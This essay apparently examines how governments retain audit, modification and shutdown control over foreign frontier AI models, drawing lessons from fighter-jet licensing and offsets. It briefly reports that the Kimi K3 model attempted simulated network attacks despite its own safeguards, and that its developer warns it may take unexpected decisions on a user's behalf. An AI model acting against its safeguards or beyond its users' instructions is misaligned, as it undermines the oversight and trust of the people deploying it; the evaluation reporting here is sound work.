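# How Much Oversight States Keep over Foreign Frontier AI Models They Deploy

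## What a state receives when it deploys a foreign AI model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China hold about ninety per cent of the computing power that frontier AI needs, and companies in those two countries have built nearly all of the top-ranked models. These figures come from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Almost any other government that wants a frontier model for public services, cyber defence or its armed forces has to get it from a foreign company that is subject to another country's export law. How much control the government keeps depends on the arrangement, and arrangements vary widely.

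The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses two AI tools in deciding asylum claims. One, available to all its asylum caseworkers since April 2026, summarizes transcripts of claimants' interviews. The other, in full use since July 2025, searches the ministry's information on claimants' home countries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the campaign group's account of its six-month investigation, finds that both tools run on GPT-4o, a model from the US company OpenAI, which the ministry reaches through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The group's earlier paper, *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), adds that the data is stored in the cloud of a third US company, Amazon.

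The Home Office can inspect its AI tool for summarising asylum interviews to some extent, because staff can compare the summaries with transcripts. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries they checked failed. That is 22 per cent, against 9 per cent in the ministry's 2024 pilot, though the marking form is unpublished and the two rates may not measure the same thing. Specialists looked at only 0.3 per cent of the summaries the tool wrote between April and July 2026, and the ministry plans no independent audit. OpenAI is not responsible for this limited checking, and the ministry would learn just as little about a British model if it checked so few summaries.

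Changing the system is harder. The Home Office can rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to summarise and how, but it cannot alter the model itself or keep using it after Microsoft retires it. Microsoft's retirement schedule lists 1 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as its replacement. The Home Office has publicly described the model only as "a Large Language Model", so outsiders cannot tell which model has written the summaries since that date.

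It looks easy for the ministry to stop using the tool. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records that the minister, Alex Norris, told Parliament in April 2026 that the tool is an aid to casework and that nobody can use it to decide a claim. If the service became unavailable, caseworkers could go back to reading whole transcripts, but they would be slower, and the ministry would need to employ enough of them to do it.

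### The three powers and the three parties

A state audits a system when it establishes, through its own tests and inspection, what the system does and how it can fail. It modifies the system when it changes the system's behaviour without needing the supplier's consent or labour. It disables the system safely when it stops it, confirms that it has stopped, and keeps the function it served going by other means. Any state can block a website, and Sweden's government cut off two American chat services in October 2026 (Euronews, *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why*, 2026). But a state that has rebuilt its casework or network defence around a model needs a replacement ready before it can disable that model safely.

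The deploying state, which wants these powers, is the government that uses the model. The supplier is the company that builds and maintains the model, often with a cloud company as host. The home government is the one whose law binds the supplier, and it can forbid exports or attach conditions to them. It does not sign the contract but can override it. In June 2026, for example, an export order led the US company Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models worldwide.

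The United States offers its partners some control over the AI systems they deploy. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) calls this sovereignty at the "deployment layer". Partners decide how to configure an AI system and what rules govern its use, while the chips, the frontier models and much of the underlying cloud remain American. Chavez, a former policy executive at Google and Microsoft, found that White House statements up to February 2026 included no guarantee of uninterrupted access and no right to keep operating if the supplier relationship or US policy changed.

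What a state can do with a foreign AI model depends heavily on whether it holds the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further. Most governments have only API access, meaning their software sends requests over a network and gets answers back while the weights stay on someone else's servers.

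Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block certain uses, such as help with a cyber-attack. Refusals that come from training are built into the weights, so they remain when a state takes the weights. Filters and monitoring are separate software. A state that takes only the weights therefore escapes some restrictions, but it also has to replace the safeguards it needs.

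### Four forms of deployment

API access gives the state the least. The state can keep a record of its own requests and the model's answers. The host can keep one too, and the CLOUD Act, a US statute, lets American authorities compel a US provider to hand over records in its possession, custody or control, wherever the servers are. Chavez notes that if the customer holds the encryption keys, this limits what the provider can produce, but the authorities still have the legal power to compel it.

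The host also decides how long each model stays available. Under Microsoft's published rules for its AI platform, a generally available version keeps fixed weights, which is useful to a ministry that has tested it. But versions normally retire eighteen months after launch, some sooner, and Microsoft grants no extensions. A customer on a standard contract can move to the replacement Microsoft has chosen when it becomes the default, move on the day the old version retires, or not move at all, in which case the service stops working. Customers usually get about ninety days to try the replacement, but Microsoft can withdraw a model on shorter notice if it has security or compliance problems.

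Under Microsoft's schedules, GPT-4.1 retires in October 2026 on the ordinary commercial cloud, which foreign ministries use. Microsoft keeps the same version until October 2027 in Azure Government, the separate cloud for US public bodies and their contractors. This is not a general rule, since GPT-4o retires on the same date in both clouds. But it shows that Microsoft can keep a model available for longer and has given US agencies that extra time.

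A supplier can instead place its model in a data centre inside the buyer's country. Cloud companies sell this as "sovereign cloud". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, distinguishes two products sold under that name. In the simpler one, the American company owns and runs the site and adds technical controls, such as a boundary that data may not cross. In the other, a local company runs the site with American technology. France has two such operators: S3NS, which is mostly owned by the defence group Thales and uses Google's cloud, and Bleu, a venture of French telecoms and IT firms that uses Microsoft's. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the two products, because its staff live in the EU but its owner is American.

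Who runs the site matters most for data. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read this promise as an implicit admission that technical controls do not remove American jurisdiction. That seems right, since the promise would be unnecessary if no such order could be made. Using a local operator removes much of the United States' ability to request data this way, but US export controls still bind the company that makes the model and its updates.

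Germany has chosen the local-operator pattern. OpenAI, Microsoft and the German software company SAP planned to launch a service in 2026 that gives public employees access to OpenAI's models through SAP's Delos Cloud, which runs on Microsoft's Azure technology. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is already in operation, and its CNAS entry lists the American company Oracle as the operator. The entry also lists more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and a budget of $3.54 billion, but it does not list a model.

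In both cases the data stays in the country. Vendors advertise this, but it is a poor indicator of who has control. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), written by two Accenture researchers in a personal capacity, points out that a law requiring local storage does not prevent a foreign company from managing the stored data. It adds that later updates can gradually move a model out of national control.

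A supplier can go further by delivering a complete air-gapped system, which has no connection to the internet or to the supplier's own network. Google made its Gemini models generally available in this form on 27 August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). GovInsider's *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI* lists three Singaporean agencies among the early customers: GovTech, which builds the government's digital services; HTX, which serves the police and other home-affairs bodies; and CSIT, a technology agency in the defence ministry.

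CSIT had more influence over the product than a customer usually has. When CSIT (2023) announced a pilot of an earlier version in November 2023, it had already been giving Google its technical requirements. On a page about the 2025 launch, Google quotes the agency's deputy chief executive on how CSIT helped shape the product's roadmap and validate the installation. A state with engineers of that quality can influence what the supplier builds, but neither Google nor CSIT promises in these announcements that the state can also look inside the model.

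Isolating the model from outside networks keeps its logs in the building and prevents anyone abroad from stopping it over a network. Someone must physically bring in each new version, so the state decides when to accept a change, though the supplier decides what is in it. The equipment remains foreign. Sambi (2026), the Google vice-president responsible for the product, says it runs on purpose-built hardware that Google supplies, and Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore* calls it "a fully managed offering". Meinhardt and colleagues say that cleared local staff usually manage such sites. They also report open questions about how complete the isolation is in practice, which outsiders can hardly settle because many of the installations are classified.

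A state receives the model itself only when the weights are open. The developer publishes the weights, usually under a licence with conditions, and a state with enough computers can run them as it likes. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that national model projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It also gives a more concrete example of government use, though with a domestic model. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. Apertus did better on that task than a version of Llama, the open-weight family from the US company Meta.

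A state that deploys an open-weight model gives up some capability, at least for the hardest work. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), who report these results in *Sovereign by necessity*, stress that the closed models ran without their outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller lead. They also report that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A ministry that runs such a model has to build the missing protections itself.

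| Form | Who holds the weights | Who can read the logs | Who installs changes | Whose law applies | Government example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Supplier or its cloud host | The state reads its own traffic; the host reads what its servers keep | Supplier or host, on its own timetable | Home government's law for model and host; the state's law for its own use | UK Home Office: asylum summaries on GPT-4o, all caseworkers from April 2026 |
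| Supplier's model in a local data centre | Supplier or local operator; the state cannot open them | Whoever runs the site, and the state for its own traffic | Supplier issues them, site operator installs them | Local law for a local operator; home government's law for the supplier and its exports | Germany: OpenAI models on SAP's Delos Cloud, launch planned for 2026. Abu Dhabi: Oracle-run government cloud, in operation |
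| Sealed installation | A copy sits on the supplier's hardware, on the state's premises | The state and the cleared staff on site | Supplier builds them, staff on site carry them in | The state's law on site; home government's export law for hardware and new versions | Singapore: Gemini for GovTech, HTX and CSIT, 2025 |
| Open weights run by the state | The state | The state | The state | The state's law and the licence terms; export law for the chips | National models on Qwen in five countries by mid-2026; Ticino's translator on the Swiss Apertus |

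A state can combine these forms. Singapore runs an American model on an isolated system and has built a national project on a Chinese model. A state that divides its work this way has an alternative if one supplier fails.

### What the market for sovereignty sells

Meinhardt and colleagues studied whether commercial offers labelled "sovereign" give governments more control. They surveyed the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI, then a wider group of smaller companies. By June 2026 they counted 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported an "AI factory" (a ready-made data centre for AI work) and 18 projects under OpenAI's programme for governments.

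The paper finds that these packages bring a state real gains in data and computing, but little control over the model itself. Records stay in the country, and local developers get chips they previously had to queue for. OpenAI lets partner countries adapt its products to local languages and sometimes to local data, but it does not let them inspect or modify the underlying systems. The paper concludes that the packages "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's equipment would have to rewrite much of its code to leave. A supplier can also withdraw without any order from its government, as OpenAI showed when it chose to shelve its British data-centre project.

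The survey draws mainly on press releases, company blogs and partner announcements, so it shows what companies promise in public. A particular government may have negotiated better or worse terms in private. Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and one author consults for Google. The funding is not much of a reason to discount the survey's conclusions, since they are unwelcome to those companies.

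The CNAS index, which covers the same market from the buyers' side, listed 184 projects in 67 countries by June 2026. More than three-fifths disclosed at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those had an American one, so about half of all the projects are known to involve a US company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model, 14 used Llama.

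Governments launched these projects to depend less on others. The index counts only initiatives with material public investment in domestic computing, models or data, so it excludes ministries that only rent a model, as the Home Office does. The share of all government AI use that depends on foreign suppliers is therefore probably well above three-fifths. There is a trend towards less dependence. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and June 2026, and about 40 per cent of model projects now train from scratch. But some of those projects may have foreign partners they have not disclosed, and roughly two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's size.

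### Why weapons are a useful comparison, and where it fails

Very few governments have run a foreign frontier model for more than two or three years, which is too short a time to learn how well a contract holds up under strain. They have decades of experience with foreign weapons. An air force may fly a foreign fighter for thirty years, and throughout that time it needs spare parts and updates from the seller and continued permission from the seller's government. It seldom gets the source code, the human-readable form of the software, which its engineers need to examine or alter the aircraft thoroughly. Buyers have tried many remedies, including building the weapon at home under licence and offsets, which are the work and technology a seller promises in return for an order.

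Part of the legal basis is also the same. In January 2025 the US government placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. A new administration withdrew that rule in May, before its main obligations took effect, but the export-control statute that authorized the rule stayed in force and was the legal basis for the order of June 2026.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Unlike a fighter aircraft, model weights can be sent over a network. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that in the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the US government had dropped most of the controls. Easy copying helps a state that already holds the weights, since a spare copy costs almost nothing and never wears out. But it makes weights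 harder to obtain in the first place, because a company that hands over one copy may lose control of all of them and so has more reason to refuse than an aircraft maker does.

States also rent models more often than they own them. After a dispute, a supplier can cut off an API within the hour, whereas a state keeps the fighters it has already bought. Satellite navigation may be the closer parallel. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial drove Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Renting does have one advantage over buying arms, because a ministry whose software works with several models may change supplier in weeks, which no air force can do with its fighters.

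AI models are also replaced quickly. Acceptance programmes for military aircraft can take three years. If a new model version came out every eighteen months, a programme of that length would outlast two successive versions before the state approved one.

The last and most fundamental difference is that nobody writes out a model's behaviour in advance. Engineers write a weapon's software to a specification, and a buyer who obtained all of it could, with enough people and time, work out what the weapon would do. A model's behaviour comes out of training, and the developer discovers much of it afterwards by testing. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, warns customers that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous. A state that holds all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3's parameters can run, copy and retrain the model, but it still has to test the model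 to find out what it does.

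## Bargaining for know-how through licensed production and offsets

Governments that buy foreign fighter jets have tried for half a century to acquire some of the engineering knowledge along with the aircraft. They have mainly used licences to build the aircraft at home and offsets, which are extra benefits the seller promises with the order. Countries buying AI now hear similar promises of data centres, training and jobs. Four fighter programmes suggest that such promises bring jobs fairly reliably, but bring engineering knowledge mostly where the buyer named it in the contract or paid its own people to develop it.

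### What a production licence hands over

Building a foreign fighter under licence requires two agreements. The governments first sign a memorandum of understanding on what the buyer may build and what the seller's country will hold back. The manufacturer then signs a commercial licence with a company in the buyer's country. The US and Japanese governments signed their memorandum for Japan's FS-X fighter in November 1988, and the American manufacturer General Dynamics signed a licence with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries six weeks later, for a fee of $60 million. The terms appear in *U.S.-Japan Codevelopment* (1990), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

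The manufacturer then supplies drawings and manufacturing instructions, the local company buys tooling and refits its plant, and staff travel in both directions. When Japan built F-15s under licence, McDonnell Douglas posted 40 technical advisers to Japanese factories and trained many Japanese technicians in the United States, as Kelley told Congress in *U.S. Military Aircraft Coproduction With Japan* (1989). Production usually starts with aircraft or parts from the original factory, and the local plants take over more of the work as they learn.

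Some components come without drawings, so the buyer has to purchase them finished. The buyer also accepts limits on how it may use the data it does receive. Japan could not pass FS-X data, or anything developed from it, to a third country without American approval. Four European countries that built the F-16 could use the data they received only to build F-16s at home.

A factory can make and replace a wing rib from a drawing without knowing why the designer chose that thickness. But it cannot safely change the rib, because nobody on site knows what else depends on it. GAO found that decades of licensed production had taught Japan a great deal about manufacturing but had not given it the critical knowledge that comes from designing an advanced aircraft. Earlier F-16 licences had covered operating, maintenance and production data. The FS-X agreement was unusual because it added some design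 data, such as wind-tunnel results.

The same gap exists in software. A program converts the engineers' source code into object code, the ones and zeros that the aircraft's computer runs. American officials agreed to give Japan source code, with the sensitive parts removed, for the F-16 computer that helps the pilot aim weapons. They described this as giving Japan the "know what" but not the "know why".

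A model's weights resemble object code, since whoever holds them can run the model without learning how the developer arrived at it. The closest thing to design data would be the developer's records of what went into training, which approaches it abandoned, how it tuned the safeguards and which tests the model failed. A state could bargain for those records even if the supplier refuses to hand over the weights.

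### Europe's share of the F-16

Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway chose the F-16 together in June 1975 and agreed to buy 348. They had set their terms while a Swedish, a French and two American designs were still competing for the order. They required the United States to buy the winning American design for its own air force, take responsibility for the programme so that the Europeans did not have to deal with the contractor alone, and give European factories a share of production. Under the resulting formula, described in GAO's study of the agreement, *Sharing the Defense Burden* (Staats 1977), American contractors would place orders in the four countries worth 10 per cent of the value of 650 US Air Force F-16s, 40 per cent of the value of the Europeans' own aircraft, and 15 per cent of the value of any sold elsewhere.

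If every aircraft costs the same, 10 per cent of 650 is 65 aircraft's worth of work, and 40 per cent of 348 is 139.2. The total of 204.2 is 58.7 per cent of the 348 aircraft the Europeans were buying, close to the 58 per cent in the agreement. A planned export of 160 aircraft to Iran would have added 24 aircraft's worth of work and raised the share to nearly 66 per cent, but Iran cancelled. The four countries would have needed about 960 export sales to earn back the whole price in work.

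The formula measured work by its monetary value, which was hard to calculate. By 1977 the two sides had not agreed which costs belonged in the total, or how to treat parts that European firms had to buy from the United States. American officials regarded the price of $6.091 million per aircraft as a goal, while the Europeans considered it a commitment. The 58 per cent applied to the group as a whole, and Belgium stood to receive work worth more than its entire purchase, while the northern countries stood to receive well under 58 per cent of the value of theirs. The US Air Force had no system for routinely checking whether the contracts added up to what it had promised.

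In June 1979 GAO counted more than $1.4 billion of orders with 30 European firms, about $180 million short of the commitment. The contractors had placed roughly nine-tenths of the promised work by the year of the first deliveries, which is a respectable result for an offset.

The transfer of technology was less complete. The US government had agreed to pass on its rights to technical data, but it did not hold rights to all of the data. Goodyear withheld the design of a brake component it had developed with its own money. An electronics firm could not license a circuit it had bought from another vendor. Staats reports that American officials believed the Europeans had understood most of these limits and had no major complaints.

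*Multinational Coproduction of Military Aerospace Systems* (Rich, Stanley and colleagues, 1981), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, estimated that joint production cost the Europeans about 34 per cent more than buying the aircraft directly. Even on favourable assumptions, their firms could match American prices on fewer than a third of the airframe and electronic items the study examined. In return for the extra cost, the four countries got stable employment, modernised factories and a stake in exports. None of them later designed its own fighter, though that had not been the main purpose.

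### Japan's F-15J and FS-X

Japan wanted to design its own aircraft and accepted much higher costs to reach that goal. Washington approved licensed production of the F-15 in June 1978. The first 14 aircraft came from the United States, and Japan was to build another 88, a plan that had grown to 173 by 1989. According to Kelley, Japan would pay two to three times the import price of an item to make it at home.

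The F-15 agreement listed technologies that the United States would not release, and officials from both countries reviewed the list every year. Japan named the items it wanted to produce, and the Pentagon reassessed how sensitive each one was. Through these reviews, Japan gained techniques for processing and bonding composite materials, along with other items that the original agreement had withheld. An official negotiating an AI contract could copy the review provision almost word for word.

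Some of the manufacturing skill spread to civil aviation. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1992) identified 40 Japanese companies that worked on the F-15 and found that 18 of them also worked on Boeing or Douglas airliners. In ten cases the same company made matching items for both. One of them, Teijin Seiki, had learned from an American firm how to make actuators, the devices that move an aircraft's control surfaces. It later beat an American competitor for the Boeing 777 actuator contract. GAO could not attribute this success to the F-15 alone, because Boeing also wanted Japanese capital and access to the Japanese market. Japan still could not develop a large airliner on its own.

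In 1985 the Japanese defence agency's research institute announced that it could develop an advanced fighter, except for the engine, for about $1 billion. The Pentagon wanted Japan to buy an American aircraft instead. They compromised on the FS-X, later renamed the F-2, an enlarged and heavily modified F-16 that the two countries would develop together under Japanese leadership. Japan paid for all of it and guaranteed American companies 40 per cent of the development budget, in effect an offset from the customer to the seller.

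The United States refused to release the source code for the F-16's flight controls, which it had given to no other country. Aircraft of this kind are unstable by design and stay in the air only because a computer continuously corrects them. Washington offered to have General Dynamics write the FS-X's software in America, while a few Japanese engineers watched, and deliver it as object code, but Japan chose to write its own.

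GAO's *U.S.-Japan Cooperative Development* (1995) reports that that decision worried US officials, who thought the flight-control software was the only serious technical obstacle to a successful first flight. In October 1993 the US Air Force offered to test the software on its own aircraft, but Japanese officials reportedly replied that they did not need the help. The prototype flew in 1995, about two years later than first planned.

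The software was only one cause of delay. A review in Washington held up the programme in early 1989, and the two companies then argued until February 1990 about who would own and pay for Japanese technology. The estimated cost of development rose by about 70 per cent, to 280 billion yen, but Japan was also designing a new radar and a new composite wing, so the cost of the refusal can't be isolated. GAO's 1990 study put the cost of each aircraft at about $61 million, compared with $28.6 million for the most advanced F-16.

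Japan did learn from the programme. GAO concluded in 1995 that Japanese engineers were gaining valuable experience in design and systems integration (making an aircraft's components work together), and that Japan would depend less on American suppliers. The US Defense Department objected that GAO had overstated the American contribution. If the department was right, Japan's own research deserves more credit. Japan had been funding work on composites, stealth and avionics since the late 1970s, and in the 1980s it flew an experimental jet with computerised flight controls.

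Japan still needed American permission for the engine. GAO's *U.S.-Japan Fighter Aircraft* (1997) reports that General Electric would let a Japanese firm build up to 76 per cent of the engine under licence, but that the United States withheld the most critical engine technologies. The United States was also entitled to receive, free of charge, any technology that Japan derived from F-16 data. In 1993 Japan asked to have 12 items recognised as its own. The United States agreed to four the next year, but the two governments had not settled the matter by the time of GAO's report.

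Japan is now developing its next fighter with Britain and Italy. Hunt (2025) writes in *Access denied* that representatives of all three countries said each would keep the means and the right to develop its own version. Japan and Italy also assemble the American F-35 but have no access to its core software.

### South Korea's missing licences

As South Korea prepared to build F-16s under licence, GAO's *U.S.-Korea Fighter Coproduction Program* (1991) warned that the new agreement did not yet specify which parts Korea could make.

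In 2014 South Korea ordered 40 F-35s. In return, it expected the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, to supply technology for the KF-X, a fighter that Korea planned to develop itself. But Lockheed needed the US government's permission to export such technology, and in April 2015 the government refused licences for four of the technologies, which concerned an advanced radar, an infrared sensor, an optical targeting system and a radio jammer. South Korea's defence minister appealed to his American counterpart in October, without success. Because South Korea had already signed for the F-35s, it had little left to bargain with.

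Korea's defence research agency and Korean companies developed the missing systems, with some foreign help. The aircraft, now called the KF-21, first flew in July 2022. A Korean company builds its American-designed engine under licence, so Korea, like Japan, still depends on American permission for the engine.

Japan and Korea both ended up with more design skill than the European F-16 partners. Some of each country's most valuable skill was in systems that the United States had refused to share and that it then paid its own engineers to develop. Other states may not be able to do the same, because Japan and Korea had large electronics industries and were willing to accept late and expensive aircraft. A small country that was equally stubborn might end up with late, expensive aircraft and little new design skill.

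### How well sellers keep their promises

Offset promises are hard to verify. India's Comptroller and Auditor General audited the country's defence offsets in a report that reached parliament in 2020. Foreign sellers should have delivered offsets worth about 192 billion rupees by the end of 2018. They claimed to have delivered 59 per cent of that, and the defence ministry had accepted only about half of what they claimed. The auditors could not find one case in which a foreign seller had transferred high technology to Indian industry.

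The US Commerce Department's annual report to Congress on offsets compiles figures from American sellers on the value of their transactions, which do not show whether the buyer's engineers learned anything. Monitoring can also weaken as a programme goes on. While Japan was developing the F-2, the US Air Force contacted American companies to check what Japan had paid them. GAO found that for the production phase, the Air Force planned to confirm only that Japan had awarded the agreed contracts, so it would never know whether American firms had received their 40 per cent share of the work. If the Pentagon found it too laborious to track that share, a ministry with a handful of AI specialists should ask for something easier to check than a percentage.

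### AI packages as offsets

A US executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to promote packages that groups of companies offer to foreign buyers. Each package combines chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and may come with federal financing. The order does not require the companies to give a buyer model weights, rights to test the models or engineering records, so a buyer who wants these would have to negotiate for them.

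Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, argues that the administration undermined this programme when it ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreigners its newest models. Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance broke in 2013, compares the damage to trust from the two events. He also reports that foreign diplomats were already frustrated because the pre-release review of Anthropic's Mythos model had at first admitted only American participants. Being left out of that review may matter as much as the order to a state that wants to oversee the models it deploys, because early testing is one of the few things a supplier can share without giving up its weights.

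The United Arab Emirates negotiated on a far larger scale. Under terms the White House published in May 2025, it agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. As with the FS-X, the customer is investing in the seller's industry. In return, the UAE mainly gets access to advanced chips. The published terms include neither the weights of closed models nor a right to inspect them.

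Chips are still a better offset than an aircraft assembly line, because the same chips can run a foreign model or train a local one, while a line built for the F-16 can make only F-16s. The benefit to the host country therefore depends largely on who decides how the chips are used. If the supplier or its cloud partner controls the whole site, the host gains construction work and some technicians' jobs but has to pay for the electricity. A state with a guaranteed share of the computing power can use it to test models and adapt open ones.

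| Offer | Weights | Right to test | Engineering knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data centre for a closed model | A copy may be in the country, but the state cannot open it | An ordinary customer's, unless the contract adds more | How to run a data centre |
| Training for officials and students | None | None | How to use the product |
| American AI Exports Program package | Not part of the standard offer | Not part of the standard offer | Depends on the deal |
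| UAE terms of May 2025 | None in the published terms | None in the published terms | How to build and run very large sites |
| Joint product work, such as Singapore's CSIT with Google | A sealed copy on site | Help in validating the installation | Some, for the engineers who take part |

Training schemes deserve particular suspicion because they are easily mistaken for a transfer of knowledge. Courses on writing prompts make civil servants better at using the supplier's product. McDonnell Douglas's advisers in Japan, by contrast, taught the licensee's staff to make the product. The equivalent for AI would have a ministry's engineers work alongside the supplier's to adapt a model to the ministry's work, test it and investigate its failures. Singapore's CSIT came closest to this in its work with Google, which was possible because it already employed people who knew what to ask for.

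### Whether to import or build

A government that thinks these terms offer too little may decide to build its own model. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, argues that this would be a mistake for "middle powers", roughly every advanced economy except the United States and China. They lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and the American companies they are chasing keep adding computing power faster than anyone else has planned to. He thinks the worst-placed government is one that has put a few hundred million into a national champion. Whenever it has reason to do more, it can tell itself that the champion is working on the problem. It may also push its ministries and companies to use an inferior product.

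One such champion, Mitsubishi Electric, had claimed success with the new radar for the FS-X fighter. According to GAO's 1990 study, company officials admitted to a visitor from American industry in March 1989 that the claims were "all hype". They feared that without the claims, the Japanese government would buy an American radar.

Leicht wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with several AI developers, covering the state's own use and setting conditions for private companies too. He distinguishes three dangers. First, a supplier may raise prices or offer a worse product, which governments can guard against by not depending on one vendor. Second, it may ration access when computing power is short, in which case it helps to have suppliers in several countries and some data centres at home. Third, it may cut the buyer off altogether, so he recommends secure national facilities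 for the most sensitive work and a weaker model from a close ally as a fallback, though he concedes that no buyer can remove this danger entirely.

He is persuasive about the frontier, since no contract or research grant will soon close the gap in computing power. He is less persuasive when he says that nobody can stockpile AI capability, because a state that holds a model's weights and enough chips has a stockpile of a kind, although it becomes outdated quickly. His framework agreements also have the weakness that South Korea encountered, which is that a developer promising ten years of access can't guarantee its government will allow it.

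The fighter cases also complicate the choice between importing and building. Japan obtained F-16 design data that no earlier F-16 licensee had received because the Pentagon believed it might actually develop its own fighter. A buyer known to have no alternative would not have got that offer. But Japan and Korea developed their own knowledge in particular systems and did not have to match the whole American aerospace industry. Both bought or licensed the engine.

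For AI, this suggests importing the frontier model and spending national research money on what suppliers are least willing to share. A ministry's engineers can use open-weight models to learn how to design tests, adapt a model to local needs, and build filters and monitoring. They can then apply much of that skill to a closed model, as far as its supplier gives them access. This costs far less than training a rival to the best American models, and the government also learns what to ask for in its next contract.

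### Rights to secure before signature

The main lesson of the KF-X is that a state should settle the following terms while it can still choose another supplier, because afterwards it will depend on the supplier's goodwill.

- A written list of everything the supplier and its government will withhold, with a yearly meeting to review each item, as Japan had for the F-15.
- Export licences in hand before the main payments fall due. If the home government later refuses or withdraws one, the price should fall by a stated amount, or the state should be free to leave without penalty.
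- A right to run the state's own tests on the exact version it will deploy, and on each replacement before the switch. The contract should name who may test, how much computing power they get and whether they may see the model without its outer filters.
- The supplier's own test results, including known failures, and notice of new ones within a fixed number of days.
- Version pinning, meaning the right to keep using one fixed version for a stated time. A foreign ministry can reasonably ask for the extra year that Microsoft gives American agencies on GPT-4.1.
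- Ownership of whatever the state adds, such as its test sets, its training data and any adapted version of the model. Without such a clause the supplier may claim the improvements, as the United States did with technology that Japan derived from the F-16.
- Disclosure of every component that belongs to another company, with proof that the supplier may pass on the rights it is selling. The F-16 partners discovered too late that some rights were not Washington's to give.
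- Knowledge commitments that an auditor can check, such as twelve named engineers working for a year with the supplier's testing team. A pledge of "$500 million in ecosystem investment" cannot be checked in any useful way.
- A guaranteed share of any local data centre's computing power, which the state may use for other companies' models.
- A notice period before withdrawal and, for the most important services, a sealed copy of the model on the state's premises that it may go on running after the contract ends.

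Few suppliers will grant all of these, and a small ministry buying a few thousand accounts will probably get none. That may not matter for an ordinary office tool, but a state that needs a model for cyber defence or military planning and cannot obtain the testing rights and the notice period should consider a weaker model on better terms.

How much know-how a buyer gets depends largely on what the seller fears losing if it refuses. In 1974, the Europeans could have bought a French or a Swedish fighter instead. State Department officials told GAO that if they had refused to license the F-15, Japan would have built a less capable aircraft from another source. A ministry has the same kind of alternative if its software works with several models and it has tested the other models on its own work.

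Buyers can also negotiate together, as Leicht recommends, and use their control over things AI companies need, such as electricity, sites or chip-making equipment. The F-16 group shows that joint bargaining works and that the partners should agree beforehand how to divide the proceeds. Denmark was still trying to secure a fair share of the work two years after signing.

Shared production also protected the Europeans. By 1977 they had spent so much on factories and tooling that, as Staats warned Congress, any large American change to the programme would cause serious political trouble with four allies. American aircraft were also going to contain European parts. A state that rents a model lacks this leverage, because the supplier loses only a customer if access ends. A country has more leverage if it hosts computing power that the supplier's other customers depend on, since the supplier would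 have to replace that capacity before it could risk a dispute.

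## Auditing a system the supplier keeps closed

A state that leaves testing rights out of a contract can end up owning equipment it cannot use. In July 1995 the British Ministry of Defence decided that eight of the 14 Chinook helicopters it was buying from Boeing should have longer range, night-vision sensors and better navigation for special forces. It expected to pay £259 million for the eight, known as the Mk3, and to have them in service in November 1998. *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, parliament's spending auditor, describes what happened instead.

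The displays for the new systems did not fit inside the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force flew Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but Britain's Ministry of Defence could not afford one, so it settled for a hybrid of old instruments and new screens. Officials wrote the contract assuming they could prove the hybrid safe by its similarity to the Dutch equipment, and they did not require an analysis of the software's code and documentation against British defence standards. But no other helicopter had this cockpit, and the Dutch evidence turned out not to cover it.

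By December 2001 the ministry had accepted all eight aircraft from the contractor. They met the contract and in places exceeded it, but without the software analysis nobody could show that the flight instruments met British standards. The ministry therefore let pilots fly the Mk3 only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and where they could steer by looking outside without relying on the displays. These restrictions allowed only a few flight trials.

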